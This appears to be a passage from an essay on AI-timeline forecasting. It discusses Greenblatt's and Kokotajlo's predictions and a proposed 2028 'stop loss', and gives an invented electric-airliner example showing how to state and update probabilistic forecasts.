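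Greenblatt's markers are much better than Amodei's earlier prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025. Greenblatt thought this had not happened by November. He also thought that reaching 90% would have shown little, because Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

Even so, Greenblatt's markers have not settled the argument. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold uplift in August puts AI behind the June marker, while the Anthropic survey's figure of 4 implies that AI had passed that marker in April. The measures aren't identical, since Greenblatt's speed-up covers all of an engineer's work, including meetings. But the larger problem is that he didn't specify whose estimate of the speed-up would count.

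### Deciding beforehand what a miss will change

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how he would update on different results. If AI met the June 2026 markers, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, and his median would be the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should admit its mistake and rely more on measured trends. Readers can hold him to his own updates, but he can't commit Anthropic to anything. One commenter expected the company to revise the prediction or quietly stop mentioning it.

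*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that the community discussing AI risk commit to pausing in January 2028 to seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation still felt "basically like it does today". The author called this a "collective stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The author suspected that fear was driving much of the discussion, and that people would keep saying AGI was just around the corner whatever happened.

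A stop-loss order works because everyone can see the price, but the author admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today" and asked readers to suggest one. If *AI 2027* turned out wrong, its supporters could say that the warning had changed events, so the author also asked them to work out beforehand how to tell that apart from a mistaken forecast.

Readers' main objection was to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered some year between 2032 and 2037 most likely, and that a quiet 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of registered predictions. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because he expected the growth of computing power to slow around 2030, after which a lack of transformative AI would be more informative. Someone else thought the policy was backwards and people should relax now and work harder as the end got near.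 The author came to agree about the date and, according to a later comment, dropped the proposal.

During the discussion, the author asked whether the *AI 2027* team had really believed in such an early date or had wanted to scare people, which might amount to crying wolf. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the timeline was that short. He now gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year earlier. The absence of AGI in January 2028 would not refute this forecast, because he gave an even chance that it would take at least another year.

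Bayes' rule can show how large the change should be. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to believe Kokotajlo and a sceptic who gives AGI a 2% chance by the end of 2027. If Kokotajlo's forecast is 23%, as it was in August 2026, and AGI doesn't arrive by then, the reader's confidence in him should fall from 50% to 44%. If his forecast is 50%, the middle of his team's range in November, the reader's confidence should fall to 34%. (Both figures assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.) Neither result justifies abandoning the subject, but the second is a good reason to rely less on the team's next date.

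A useful commitment would therefore name an observation, a date and a new probability. If forecasters later learn something that makes the promised change look foolish, they should be free to break the commitment, as long as they explain why. Without a commitment, they can decide what a miss means after seeing it, and Tetlock's experts generally concluded that their misses meant very little.

### A worked statement

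In this invented example, an aviation analyst forecasts in December 2026 when an electric airliner will first carry paying passengers. His resolution criteria say that the plane must have at least 50 seats, batteries must supply all its power, and an airline must sell tickets to the public. These are his probabilities:

| By the end of | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
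| Chance of a first flight | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% | 94% |

His most likely year is 2032, with 11%. For a headline, he could write:

> Electric airliners have an even chance of carrying passengers by the end of 2034.

The words "even chance" matter because half of the public in the Bank of England's experiment saw little uncertainty in a central forecast presented on its own. The choice of the median is based on its mathematical properties and on judgement, since none of the experiments compared readers' understanding of median and modal dates.

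With more space, he could publish three lines:

> There is a 50% chance of a first flight by the end of 2034, and a 6% chance of none this century. There is an 80% chance that the first flight comes between the start of 2031 and the end of 2050. The most likely single year is 2032, but there is a 70% chance of no flight by the end of that year.

The interval has the best experimental support. People tend to call a forecast right if the outcome falls inside the stated limits, and giving a best and worst case raised trust in climate scientists. The median has to appear with the interval, because the interval's midpoint is the end of 2040, six years later than the median. The reason to state the chance of "none this century" is honesty more than proven benefit, and the sea-level experiment suggests that stating it could lose him some trust. The line about 2032 is also based on judgement. Somebody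 will ask for the most likely year, and he should give the 70% with it so that newspapers don't print the year alone.

Suppose 2032 ends without a flight, and two manufacturers have abandoned their designs. The analyst could then publish this notice:

> No electric airliner has carried paying passengers yet. The December 2026 forecast put the chance of a first flight by the end of 2040 at 75%. Six years without one would lower that to 64%, but the new figure is 50% because two manufacturers have given up. The median has moved from the end of 2034 to the end of 2040, and three of those six years are due to the passing of time. The most likely year in the old forecast was 2032, with a 70% chance of no flight by the end of that year.

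The 64% is 45 ÷ 70, because the original table put 70% of the probability after 2032 and 45 points of that between 2033 and 2040. The same calculation puts the old forecast's median at the end of 2037.

The snow experiments support publishing the change, although the forecaster may lose more trust if the new date reverses advice that people were planning to follow, such as when to build charging stations. A regular schedule for updates may help him avoid keeping the old date too long. The AI Futures Project, for example, has published an update every few months since December 2025.

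None of the experiments tested whether readers can follow the step from 75% to 64%. If a newspaper has room for only one comparison, the forecaster should offer 64% and 50%. Both are probabilities for the same deadline after the same six years, so the difference between them comes only from his change of mind.
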